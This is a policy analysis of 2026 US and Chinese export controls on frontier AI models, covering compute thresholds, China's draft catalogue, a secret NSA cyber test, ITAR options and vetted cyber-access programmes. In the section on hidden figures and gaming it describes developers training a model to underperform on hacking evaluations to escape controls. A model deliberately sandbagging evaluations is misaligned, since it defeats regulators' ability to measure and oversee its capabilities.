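The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it. The last recorded step for both the House bill and a Senate version from December 2025 is a referral to the Senate Banking Committee. Both bills will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

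A court might have answered the question sooner. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Legion was building Fable 5 into its products, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to throw out the order. It planned to ask for an injunction in the meantime.

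According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud and that the order exceeded what Congress had authorised. It also appealed to the free flow of information. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the government at the time, did not join the suit.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but she is right that the end of the case did not change the law. The government never had to explain in court why access is an export, and it could still send another company the same letter.

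### Why the new rule for chips does not help with models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since found a way to control some remote use without calling it an export. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in data centres in other countries. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop this. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

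The rule, in a new section 744.24, controls what people may do with the chips after export. For example, an American company shipping advanced chips to a data centre in Norway needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so an operator cannot get under the threshold just by splitting the work between them.

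The requirement also applies after the chips arrive. If the Norwegian data centre first serves local customers and later rents that much capacity to a Chinese company, the change of use needs a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. In January, BIS had already taken a similar approach in a Federal Register rule that made some chip exports to China depend on the buyer screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

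All of this depends on a controlled item crossing a border. BIS can attach conditions to the chips in Norway because they were exported. But a hosted model can stay on servers in the United States while people use it from anywhere, which leaves no shipment to attach conditions to. BIS could not control the model through the chips it runs on either, because chips that an American company buys and uses in Virginia are never exported.

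BIS would have a stronger basis for imposing conditions if the provider ran the model abroad, because the chips and a copy of the weights would have left the country. But a provider that disliked those conditions could go back to serving its foreign customers from the United States.

The design of the chip rule also counts somewhat against the government's theory in June. If using a remote machine were an export, BIS could have required a licence for the rental without bringing in the shipment of the chips. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. But BIS has not conceded the point, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule came out.

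### Would sanctions law work better?

Sanctions might seem a better tool than export controls, because they can cover services as well as goods. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President declare an emergency and restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so Treasury would not need to treat using a model over the internet as an export of goods.

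But the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), stops the President from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The statute that authorizes the EAR has no such limit. Commerce also could not simply adopt Treasury's broader reading, because the two departments act under different statutes.

Harvard Law Review considers whether one existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873 on information and communications technology, could apply. The order was written to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States, not to keep American technology in, and it targets foreign adversaries, which would not explain a ban on Canadians. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

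## Which models would a rule cover?

Governments have so far defined the frontier models a rule would cover in three ways. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. China's draft export rules of October 2026 use the same threshold but add criteria for a model's size and world ranking. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves the decision to the NSA, which uses a secret test of how well a model can hack.

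A model's computing power and size are fairly easy to measure, but they are poor guides to what it can do. Testing its abilities comes closer to what governments worry about, but is harder to do well, and outsiders can't check a test that is secret.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule's entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 50,000 of them would take about 58 days to reach the threshold. Only a few companies could afford training on that scale in early 2025.

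Exporting such weights generally required a licence, with easier terms for companies from close allies. To store weights in a data centre abroad, a company also had to meet security conditions, since thieves can copy a badly guarded file wherever it is stored.

The rule excluded open-weight models. It also exempted a closed model if open-weight models were as capable, because there is little point in restricting a model when foreigners can download one that is just as good. This exemption is sensible, but someone has to decide which abilities to compare and then test them. For example, Fable 5 might have been exempt if judged on the tasks in Amazon's report, where the open-weight Kimi K2.7 did as well, but controlled if judged on a broader test of hacking.

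The exemption could also have become very wide. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performs nearly as well overall as the best closed models, according to *New AI "Brains"* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV News. If that is right, the rule would by then have covered only the few closed models still ahead of Kimi K3.

Accounts differ on whether the Trump administration rescinded the rule, as the newsletter AI Central writes, or only stopped enforcing it. Both are partly right, because BIS announced the rescission and told its officials not to enforce the rule, but didn't remove the entry for model weights from the regulations until 18 months later.

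### A temporary listing under 0Y521

The quickest way for BIS to control weights again would be 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested. It exists for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent classification. The Y stands for the letter of the item's type, such as D for software or E for technology. BIS would probably put weights under 0E521, because it treated them as technology in 4E091.

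To use the category, BIS needs the agreement of the State and Defense departments. It must also find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. Exports to every country except Canada then need a licence. The listing lapses after a year, and BIS can normally extend it twice if the US government has asked other countries to adopt the same control.

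In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, which it could describe by listing the software's functions. A frontier model does too many things to be described that way, so BIS would probably have to use training compute or a test score instead. Unlike an is-informed letter, a temporary listing would be public and bind every company, but BIS would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

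### How to estimate training compute

A developer can work out roughly how much computing a model will take before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the pieces of words the model reads. For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per active parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

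Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. That is just over the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26.

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25. That is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, even though this model has more than twice as many parameters as the other one. It would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

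The formula is approximate and covers only the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers then have the model attempt problems, often millions of them, and train it further on the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, in addition to the operations needed to learn from it. A rule has to specify whether to count the computation used for these attempts, for abandoned training runs and for text generated by another model. These choices could determine whether a model near the threshold needs a licence.

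### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue has a list of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and a longer list of restricted ones, which need an export licence, according to a translators' note to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

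The draft would restrict the weights and know-how of a large model that meets any of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The parameter threshold covers the large mixture-of-experts model that the American rule would have missed. The table also includes a small model trained on a larger model's answers, with 50 billion active parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. The table assumes that none of the models' weights have been published.

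| Model | Training compute | US Diffusion Rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, all active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered, unless an open-weight model is as capable | Restricted because of its compute |
| 2.4 trillion parameters, 100 billion active, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Restricted because of its size |
| 50 billion parameters, all active, 1 trillion tokens of another model's answers | 3 × 10^23 | Not covered | Restricted only if it ranks in the top ten |

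DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says that Chinese companies expanding abroad could face more clearly defined restrictions. That is fair for compute and parameters, which a company can count for itself, but less true of the ranking. A company can't know in advance how its rivals will perform, and different rankings put different models in the top ten.

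China's proposal would ban some technologies from export outright, including large models that provide services after training on the country's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, according to Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). The ban would also cover high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that are specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes both categories similarly.

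These bans depend on a model's training data or purpose, so they can apply to models of any size. Losing a small model trained on secret government records could be dangerous for China, even if the model was otherwise mediocre.

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, but only restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, according to *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, while few people have a legitimate use for malware that keeps changing its form.

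### What China counts as an export

The Chinese ministry's position on hosted access is the opposite of the one the US government took in June. Its spokesperson told Xinhua that the test for an export is whether restricted technology leaves China. Under that test, installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model questions) is not.

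Suppose a German carmaker wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If its engineers send their questions to servers in China, nobody needs a licence. If the carmaker wants a copy in its own data centre in Stuttgart, the Chinese developer has to apply for a licence. If the developer runs the model on its own cloud in Frankfurt, that still counts as an export, but the developer can use an "automatic" licence, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as a company files. The rule doesn't cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

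The spokesperson's assurance about hosted access mentioned only restricted models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises a later explanation, from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, as covering services that use any model under the controls. It would be odd to ban the export of a model trained on core data but let foreigners query it freely, so a company with such a model would be wise to ask before offering hosted access.

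The rule does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the size limit, but its published weights would need no licence. CCTV News reports that its developer, Moonshot, created its own architecture and built up a systematic set of training methods. Publishing the weights does not reveal all of this, and Moonshot could still need a licence to sell the unpublished part to a foreign laboratory.

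Publishing a restricted model for the first time does count as an export, but the automatic licence covers that too. China would therefore let a developer release its model to the whole world almost immediately, but would review a sale of the same weights to a single foreign customer. The ministry defends this as support for open-source innovation, but it makes little sense as a way to protect secrets.

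AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. In CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), the spokesperson called the revision routine and said it did not target any country. The details suggest that China mostly wants to keep its technology at home while still selling access to it. The ban on malware technology deals with misuse more directly, but the rules for large models would not affect a foreign hacker's access through an ordinary API account.

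### What already applies in China

The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, and the proposed bans and licences do not apply until the ministries put a revised catalogue into force. Since October 16, however, companies have had to register each deal on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting any technology in the draft. They must give the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun by that date but were not complete.

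Companies have to register when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by giving notice. Covering takeovers is important because a foreign buyer could otherwise get control of a model by buying its developer, even if no files were sent abroad.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. It calls this an approval, but the announcement only requires companies to register. This requirement also covers the technologies whose export China proposes to ban. Under the announcement alone, a registered company could therefore keep exporting them until the ban takes effect, although China's laws on data and state secrets could still prevent it.

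### The NSA's secret test

Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose advanced cyber abilities are above a set threshold. It sets no figure for compute or size. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days from June 2 to develop a classified process for measuring those abilities and to set the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and other officials.

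The label has no export consequences of its own. It matters mainly for the order's voluntary reviews, and the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, which is how Lutnick could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. BIS could use the same powers to act on the NSA's findings, by sending a letter to any company whose model passed the threshold.

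There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If developers could see the tasks, they could train a model to do well or badly on them. Some tasks may also reveal weaknesses in real systems, or show what the NSA knows how to attack.

But keeping the threshold secret causes problems. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and the government shares its assessments "as appropriate". A start-up that wants to build a product on the model, or a foreign bank choosing a supplier, may have no way to find out. The NSA could also change the threshold without telling the public. This secrecy may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it is much harder to justify when crossing the threshold can lead to a fine.

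The test for a "covered frontier model" measures only hacking ability, which is narrower than the name suggests. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, so a government that also worried about biological weapons would need another test.

### Cheaper training and distillation

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If a laboratory found a way to train the 1.2 × 10^26-operation model with a third of the computing, it would need only 4 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be just as capable but fall outside the American rule. BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would then also cover older, weaker models that developers had trained less efficiently. Even a fixed threshold covers more models far behind the frontier as companies buy more chips.

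A parameter threshold is even easier to avoid, because a developer can train a smaller model on more text. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes as much computing as training one with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. China's decision to use both tests therefore makes sense, although a well-trained mixture-of-experts model with 1.9 trillion parameters could fall below both thresholds.

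Rankings keep up with progress automatically. But a top-ten list always includes ten models, even if none of them is dangerous, and it drops a dangerous model once ten better ones exist. This works fairly well for protecting a country's lead but not for keeping hacking tools from criminals, since an old model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out. China's ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which also suits protecting a lead better than keeping tools from criminals.

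Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, causes bigger problems for all these counts. The small model in the table took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about a four-hundredth of what the 1-trillion-parameter model took. Generating all the answers with that larger model would add about 2 × 10^24 operations. Even a rule that counted both would miss the small model by a wide margin. The small model would probably be worse than its teacher overall, but it could be nearly as good at the one skill the answers covered. If that skill were hacking, a test could detect it, provided the NSA thought to test such a small model.

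### Tools and safeguards

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. An agent can run programs, look things up, check its work and try again hundreds of times without changing the model's weights. A team linked to Shanghai AI Lab built Agents-A1 to see how far such work could improve a model without making it bigger. Xiaozhua (2026), in *Is a 35B Model Catching Up with 1T Frontier Models?*, asks whether its 35 billion parameters can match rivals with a trillion. Even if they can do so only sometimes, a rule based on size would miss such a system.

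A hacking test can include tools, but the tester has to choose which ones and how long to let the model work. A poor result may mean only that the tester stopped the test too early. An attacker with better software, or more money to spend on attempts, could get further with the same model. The NSA would therefore need to retest important models as tools improve, including those it had already found to be below the threshold.

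China's draft treats agents separately, but its ban depends on what an agent is for. A specialised agent for running a power grid would be easy to recognise. A general agent that could run the grid just as well might not be covered, because it is not specially or mainly for that purpose.

Safeguards make a model less useful to attackers without making it less capable. Any rule based on compute or parameters would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they differ only in their safeguards. This is right for exports of weights, because a new owner could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but too strict for hosted access, where the safeguards still work.

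The executive order does not say whether the NSA should test models with their safeguards on. Testing without safeguards shows what would happen if someone stole the weights, while testing with them on, and trying hard to get around them, shows what an ordinary user could do. A sensible rule would use the first test to decide who may hold the weights and the second to decide who may use the hosted model. Lutnick's June letter did not make this distinction.

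### Hidden figures and gaming

Developers of closed models often keep their parameter counts and training data secret, so a regulator has to rely on the training compute they report. It can roughly check that figure against the number of chips a company used and for how long. A company that rented 50,000 H100s for two months could plausibly have trained a model with 10^26 operations, but it might instead have used the chips to serve customers or split the time between several models.

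A developer can also keep a model just outside a rule's scope. It might end the main training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and then improve the model with methods that the rule doesn't count. To stay out of the top ten, it could keep its best version off public rankings, though it would lose some publicity. In a government test, it could submit an early version or train the model to perform badly on anything that looked like hacking. Keeping the test secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the developer can train the model to perform badly at hacking without seeing the questions.

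Publishing the weights is the most troubling way to avoid the controls, because it is legal under both export rules. A company that found licences too burdensome could release its model to everyone, including the people the rules are meant to keep it from. American companies with valuable closed models would rarely do this, since they would be giving away what they sell, but a company that already makes its money in other ways might.

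The most workable rule would probably use compute to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and the test results to decide which controls apply. Developers would know in advance whether they had to take part, and a large but harmless model would not need a licence. The government would also need the power to test smaller models it had reason to think were dangerous, because distilled models trained with little compute would otherwise go untested.

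## What would change if a model were treated as a weapon under ITAR?

If the US government thought the strongest models were too dangerous for dual-use rules, it could put them on the State Department's US Munitions List, alongside missiles and fighter jets. Exporters would then usually need permission before exporting them, whereas the EAR, according to BIS's *General Prohibitions*, lets them export without a licence unless a rule requires one.

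The U.S. Munitions List probably covers some military AI already. General-purpose models like Claude and GPT don't fit any existing entry well, but the State Department would have less trouble adding an entry for them than the list's name suggests.

### How something gets onto the list

*Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, section 120.3 of ITAR (eCFR), sets out the basic test. The State Department may treat an item as a "defense article" if it matches an entry on the U.S. Munitions List or performs as well as something that does. The department can also add an item that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The buyer's intended use does not by itself decide whether an item is a defense article.

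Many entries cover only things that are "specially designed" for a military purpose. The definition in section 120.41 (eCFR, *Specially designed*) can cover any software for use in or with a defense article, but it excludes general-purpose software and software whose developer knew that both military and civilian products would use it. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts.

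These exclusions should protect most commercial models. A laboratory that sells the same model to banks and to the Pentagon can easily show that it built a general assistant. Taking the Pentagon's money for development is riskier, because eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes developmental electronic systems that the Defense Department pays for, unless the contract says they are for both civil and military use. Whether a model is an "electronic system" is debatable, but it would be sensible to include that statement in the contract.

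### Models built for war

Several entries could already cover military AI, including those for fire control systems, flight controls that let drones swarm without human input, software specially designed for signals intelligence, military code-breaking software, and tools that simulate the effects of nuclear explosions. Some of these entries, including the ones for fire control and swarming, don't use the phrase "specially designed", so the general-purpose exclusion doesn't apply to them.

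According to Friling Law, the State Department often looks at whether an AI function is uniquely military, optimised for the battlefield and built deeply into a weapon. A system that ranks targets and recommends strikes would probably fall under ITAR, while one that predicts when engines need maintenance may stay under the EAR. Training data can also come under ITAR if it reveals how a listed weapon performs.

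Suppose a contractor tunes a commercial model to choose jamming signals against enemy radar. The tuned version is software for use with an electronic warfare system, and the contractor would have difficulty arguing that it is general-purpose. The original model stays under the EAR, even though the two sets of weights may be nearly identical.

### Could State list a commercial model?

Mythos 5 is a harder case because its hacking ability is part of a general-purpose model. The nearest existing entry is probably the one for electronic warfare, which includes equipment that hinders the "operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics". A model that shut down an enemy's network would fit that wording. But the entry's examples are jamming and countermeasures, so stretching it to cover a chatbot would be disputed.

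State has an easier option in Category XXI, which holds articles that no other category describes until State amends the list. The Director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy decides what goes into it. eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* requires that decision to take into account what the article can do and what controls other countries impose.

The government would have a good argument on the first point. The NSA's red teams were reportedly using Mythos before the June shutdown, which suggests it offered a real intelligence advantage. The government's argument would be weaker on the second point, since even China's draft rules do not restrict hosted access.

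State could also add a permanent entry to the U.S. Munitions List. In a January 2025 rule, the State Department (2025) said that the list should contain items that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage or, for firearms, have an inherently military function. It revises the list fairly often. The *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (State Department, 2025), a final rule from that August, added some items and removed others. A newer proposal, open for public comment until November 30, 2026, would narrow the list to the most sensitive items and add licence exemptions, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Adding a product with hundreds of millions of users would go against that trend.

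A developer that isn't sure whether ITAR covers its model can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. State consults the Defense and Commerce departments, gives a preliminary response within 10 working days, and will consider speeding up a case that has taken more than 45 days. The developer can appeal the decision within State. Going to court would be harder, because section 120.20 says these decisions are not reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency.

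### What the developer would have to do

The laboratory would first have to register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Lexaris' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*, a reprint of the rules, says that making a defense article even once triggers this duty, whether or not the maker exports it. Businesses that produce only unclassified technical data are exempt, and a laboratory might try to claim this exemption for its weights, but it would still have to register to get an export licence.

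A new registrant pays $3,000 a year. It must keep records for five years and tell the State Department within five days if its directors or senior officers change. It must also give 60 days' notice before selling control of the company to a foreign buyer.

The laboratory would then need approval to export technical data or provide a "defense service". Technical data includes information needed to build or operate a defense article and software directly related to one, so the weights of a listed model would probably qualify. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the second term to include helping a foreign person modify, operate or use a defense article, whether in the United States or abroad.

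ITAR's definition of a defense service could settle the argument over whether hosted access is an export, which it probably is not under the EAR. If the model were a defense article, the State Department could say that a company running it for a foreign customer was helping that customer use it, and was therefore performing a defense service. ITAR counts performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export.

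It would also be harder to escape the rules by publishing the weights. ITAR excludes information in the "public domain", but the definitions reprinted by Lexaris limit this to information published through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and patents, or released in any form with the approval of the responsible government agency. Posting a listed model's weights online without approval probably wouldn't qualify, and Friling Law warns that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation.

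Some countries would be almost entirely off limits. The State Department has a policy of denying licences for countries under a US arms embargo, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) gives China as an example. The State Department (2021) added Russia, with a limited exception, after finding that the Russian government had used chemical weapons. The ordinary licence exemptions generally don't apply to these countries either. If hosted access were a defense service, the laboratory would have to prevent their citizens from using the hosted model as well as from obtaining its weights.

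### One laboratory, three countries

Suppose the State Department has put a frontier model in Category XXI and treats its weights as technical data. The San Francisco laboratory that made the model employs a British engineer, rents space in a Norwegian data centre, and has a German customer that wants to fine-tune the model to design industrial pumps.

The engineer can't open the weights, even in San Francisco, until the State Department approves the release. An exemption for some trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, which appears in Lexaris' *General Policies and Provisions*, might cover her. But past citizenships count under ITAR, so the department's policy would be to refuse approval if she was a Chinese citizen as a child. If she becomes a US permanent resident, she is no longer a foreign person and needs no approval.

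The laboratory can keep a properly encrypted backup in Norway without a licence, because ITAR has much the same exception for encrypted files as the EAR. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the file must be for the laboratory itself, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive it.

This exception only lets the laboratory store a backup. The weights have to be decrypted before a computer can run the model, and using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States counts as a release, even if Americans operate the machines and no Norwegian sees the file. The laboratory therefore needs a licence to serve customers from machines in Norway.

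The German customer needs a copy of the weights and help tuning them. A technical assistance agreement, a contract that the State Department has to approve, could cover both. If the customer tuned the model on the laboratory's American servers and never received the weights, the laboratory would probably still need an agreement, because it would be helping a foreigner modify a defense article.

Under section 120.11(c) of ITAR, a defense article also stays under control after someone incorporates it into an unlisted product. If the company puts its tuned model into the control software for a pump, it needs State's approval to sell the pump to a Swiss waterworks or transfer it to another German company. There is no minimum share of American content, so the company needs approval even if the model is 1 percent of the pump's value.

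The rule on incorporation doesn't obviously cover a distilled model. If the German company trained its own model on the American model's answers, its product would contain none of the original weights.

The table compares these steps with what the EAR requires. The middle column applies if the model is EAR99, the residual category, and nobody involved is on a restricted list or planning a prohibited use. The last column applies if BIS has sent the laboratory a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

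| Step | ITAR, unless an exemption applies | EAR, ordinary rules | EAR, after a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory makes the model | Registration with State | Nothing | Nothing |
| The British engineer opens the weights in San Francisco | State licence | No licence | BIS licence |
| The laboratory stores a properly encrypted backup in Norway | No licence | No licence | No licence |
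| The laboratory runs the model in Norway | State licence | No licence | BIS licence |
| The German customer receives the weights and help with tuning | State-approved agreement | No licence | BIS licence |
| The customer tunes the model on servers in the United States | Probably a State-approved agreement | No licence | BIS licence, on doubtful legal authority |
| The customer sells a pump containing the model to a Swiss buyer | State approval for the reexport | No licence | Depends partly on the American share of the pump's value |

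The last row would cause arguments under the EAR. The pump would probably stay well under the usual 25 percent limit on American content. It is much less clear how to value the American share of a tuned model sold on its own, when the original was very expensive to train and could be tuned in a weekend.

Treating the model as a weapon under ITAR would also change the rules for a foreign engineer who used the model without seeing its weights. According to older guidance in the University of Pittsburgh's *Export*, a foreign person in the United States can operate an EAR-controlled item without a licence. Under ITAR, teaching her to use the model could be a defense service.

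### Is a frontier model enough like a weapon?

ITAR has some advantages. Companies have a clear main duty to get permission before a foreigner receives the model or help with it. The State Department has long experience of vetting recipients, and can check what happens to exports afterwards through a programme called Blue Lantern. The maximum civil fine is usually more than three times the EAR's. ITAR would be a reasonable choice for an official who wanted a dozen trusted foreign institutions, and nobody else, to hold the weights.

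Nobody designed Claude as a weapon, which is a good argument against controlling it under the existing "specially designed" entries, but State could still use Category XXI. A general tool can give a military advantage, and encryption software spent years on the Munitions List despite its civilian uses.

The number of users is a much bigger problem. According to Just Security, both ITAR and the EAR were built for transfers between known parties. A missile maker may have a few dozen foreign customers, whereas Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. ITAR's registration fee for busy exporters is $4,000 a year plus $1,100 for each approval beyond the fifth. If a laboratory needed separate approvals for a million foreign customers, it would owe about $1.1 billion.

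The State Department would presumably write an exemption before letting that happen. But an exporter using an exemption must normally record each recipient's name, address and stated use of the item. A student in Madrid would have to provide these details before asking for help with her homework. Many foreign customers would prefer a Chinese model, much as some satellite buyers looked for suppliers not subject to ITAR.

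Foreign competition also matters less under the ITAR test. The EAR has provisions for relaxing controls on items available from foreign sources. The factors for Category XXI mention other countries' controls but not whether their companies sell equivalent products. State could therefore list an American model even if an uncontrolled foreign model had the same abilities.

The Law Reform Institute's researchers, writing in Just Security, favour narrower controls focused on the most sensitive subjects. They also want regulators to consider what foreign models can do.

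State could limit a Munitions List entry to the unpublished weights of models that pass a government test of hacking ability, and exempt hosted use with working safeguards. Only the few people who need the weights would then face strict vetting. But BIS could write much the same rule under the EAR, without requiring State's approval for every transfer of a foreign product, such as a German pump, that ITAR would cover because of the model.

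## Who would be allowed to use the strongest models, and how would they be checked?

The June 2026 order let Americans use Anthropic's two models and barred foreigners. AI companies' own restrictions mostly depend on what work the user does. Anthropic and OpenAI let vetted security teams use their models for hacking-related work that the companies block for the public, and the US government now helps choose some of those teams.

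### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On June 2 Anthropic opened it to 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) notes that new members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria.

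Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Anthropic thinks the true figure is much higher because only some partners answered its survey. Some of these vulnerabilities may not have been fixed yet.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to people who cannot use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask it to write an attack. This is much safer than open access, although a list of unrepaired flaws would still be valuable to a thief.

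In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted teams less restricted versions of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the public models block most security work because the skills needed to fix a flaw also help people exploit it. The table shows the new tiers, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

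| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

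Biomedical researchers have a separate route to access. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 without its cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations can apply through either the cyber programme or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards on, which is sensible because a bank's security testers don't need help with biology.

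### OpenAI's programme and the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has three levels, according to Claw Times. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders get the same model with more precise safeguards. A small group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to allow more security work.

OpenAI designed those levels itself. But two White House offices asked the company to initially limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

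OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners on June 26. According to Fortune (2026), it called the step voluntary and said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, so it is unclear whether officials chose the partners or just approved OpenAI's list. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company said this process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI cooperated because it thought that was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad release.

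### The voluntary framework

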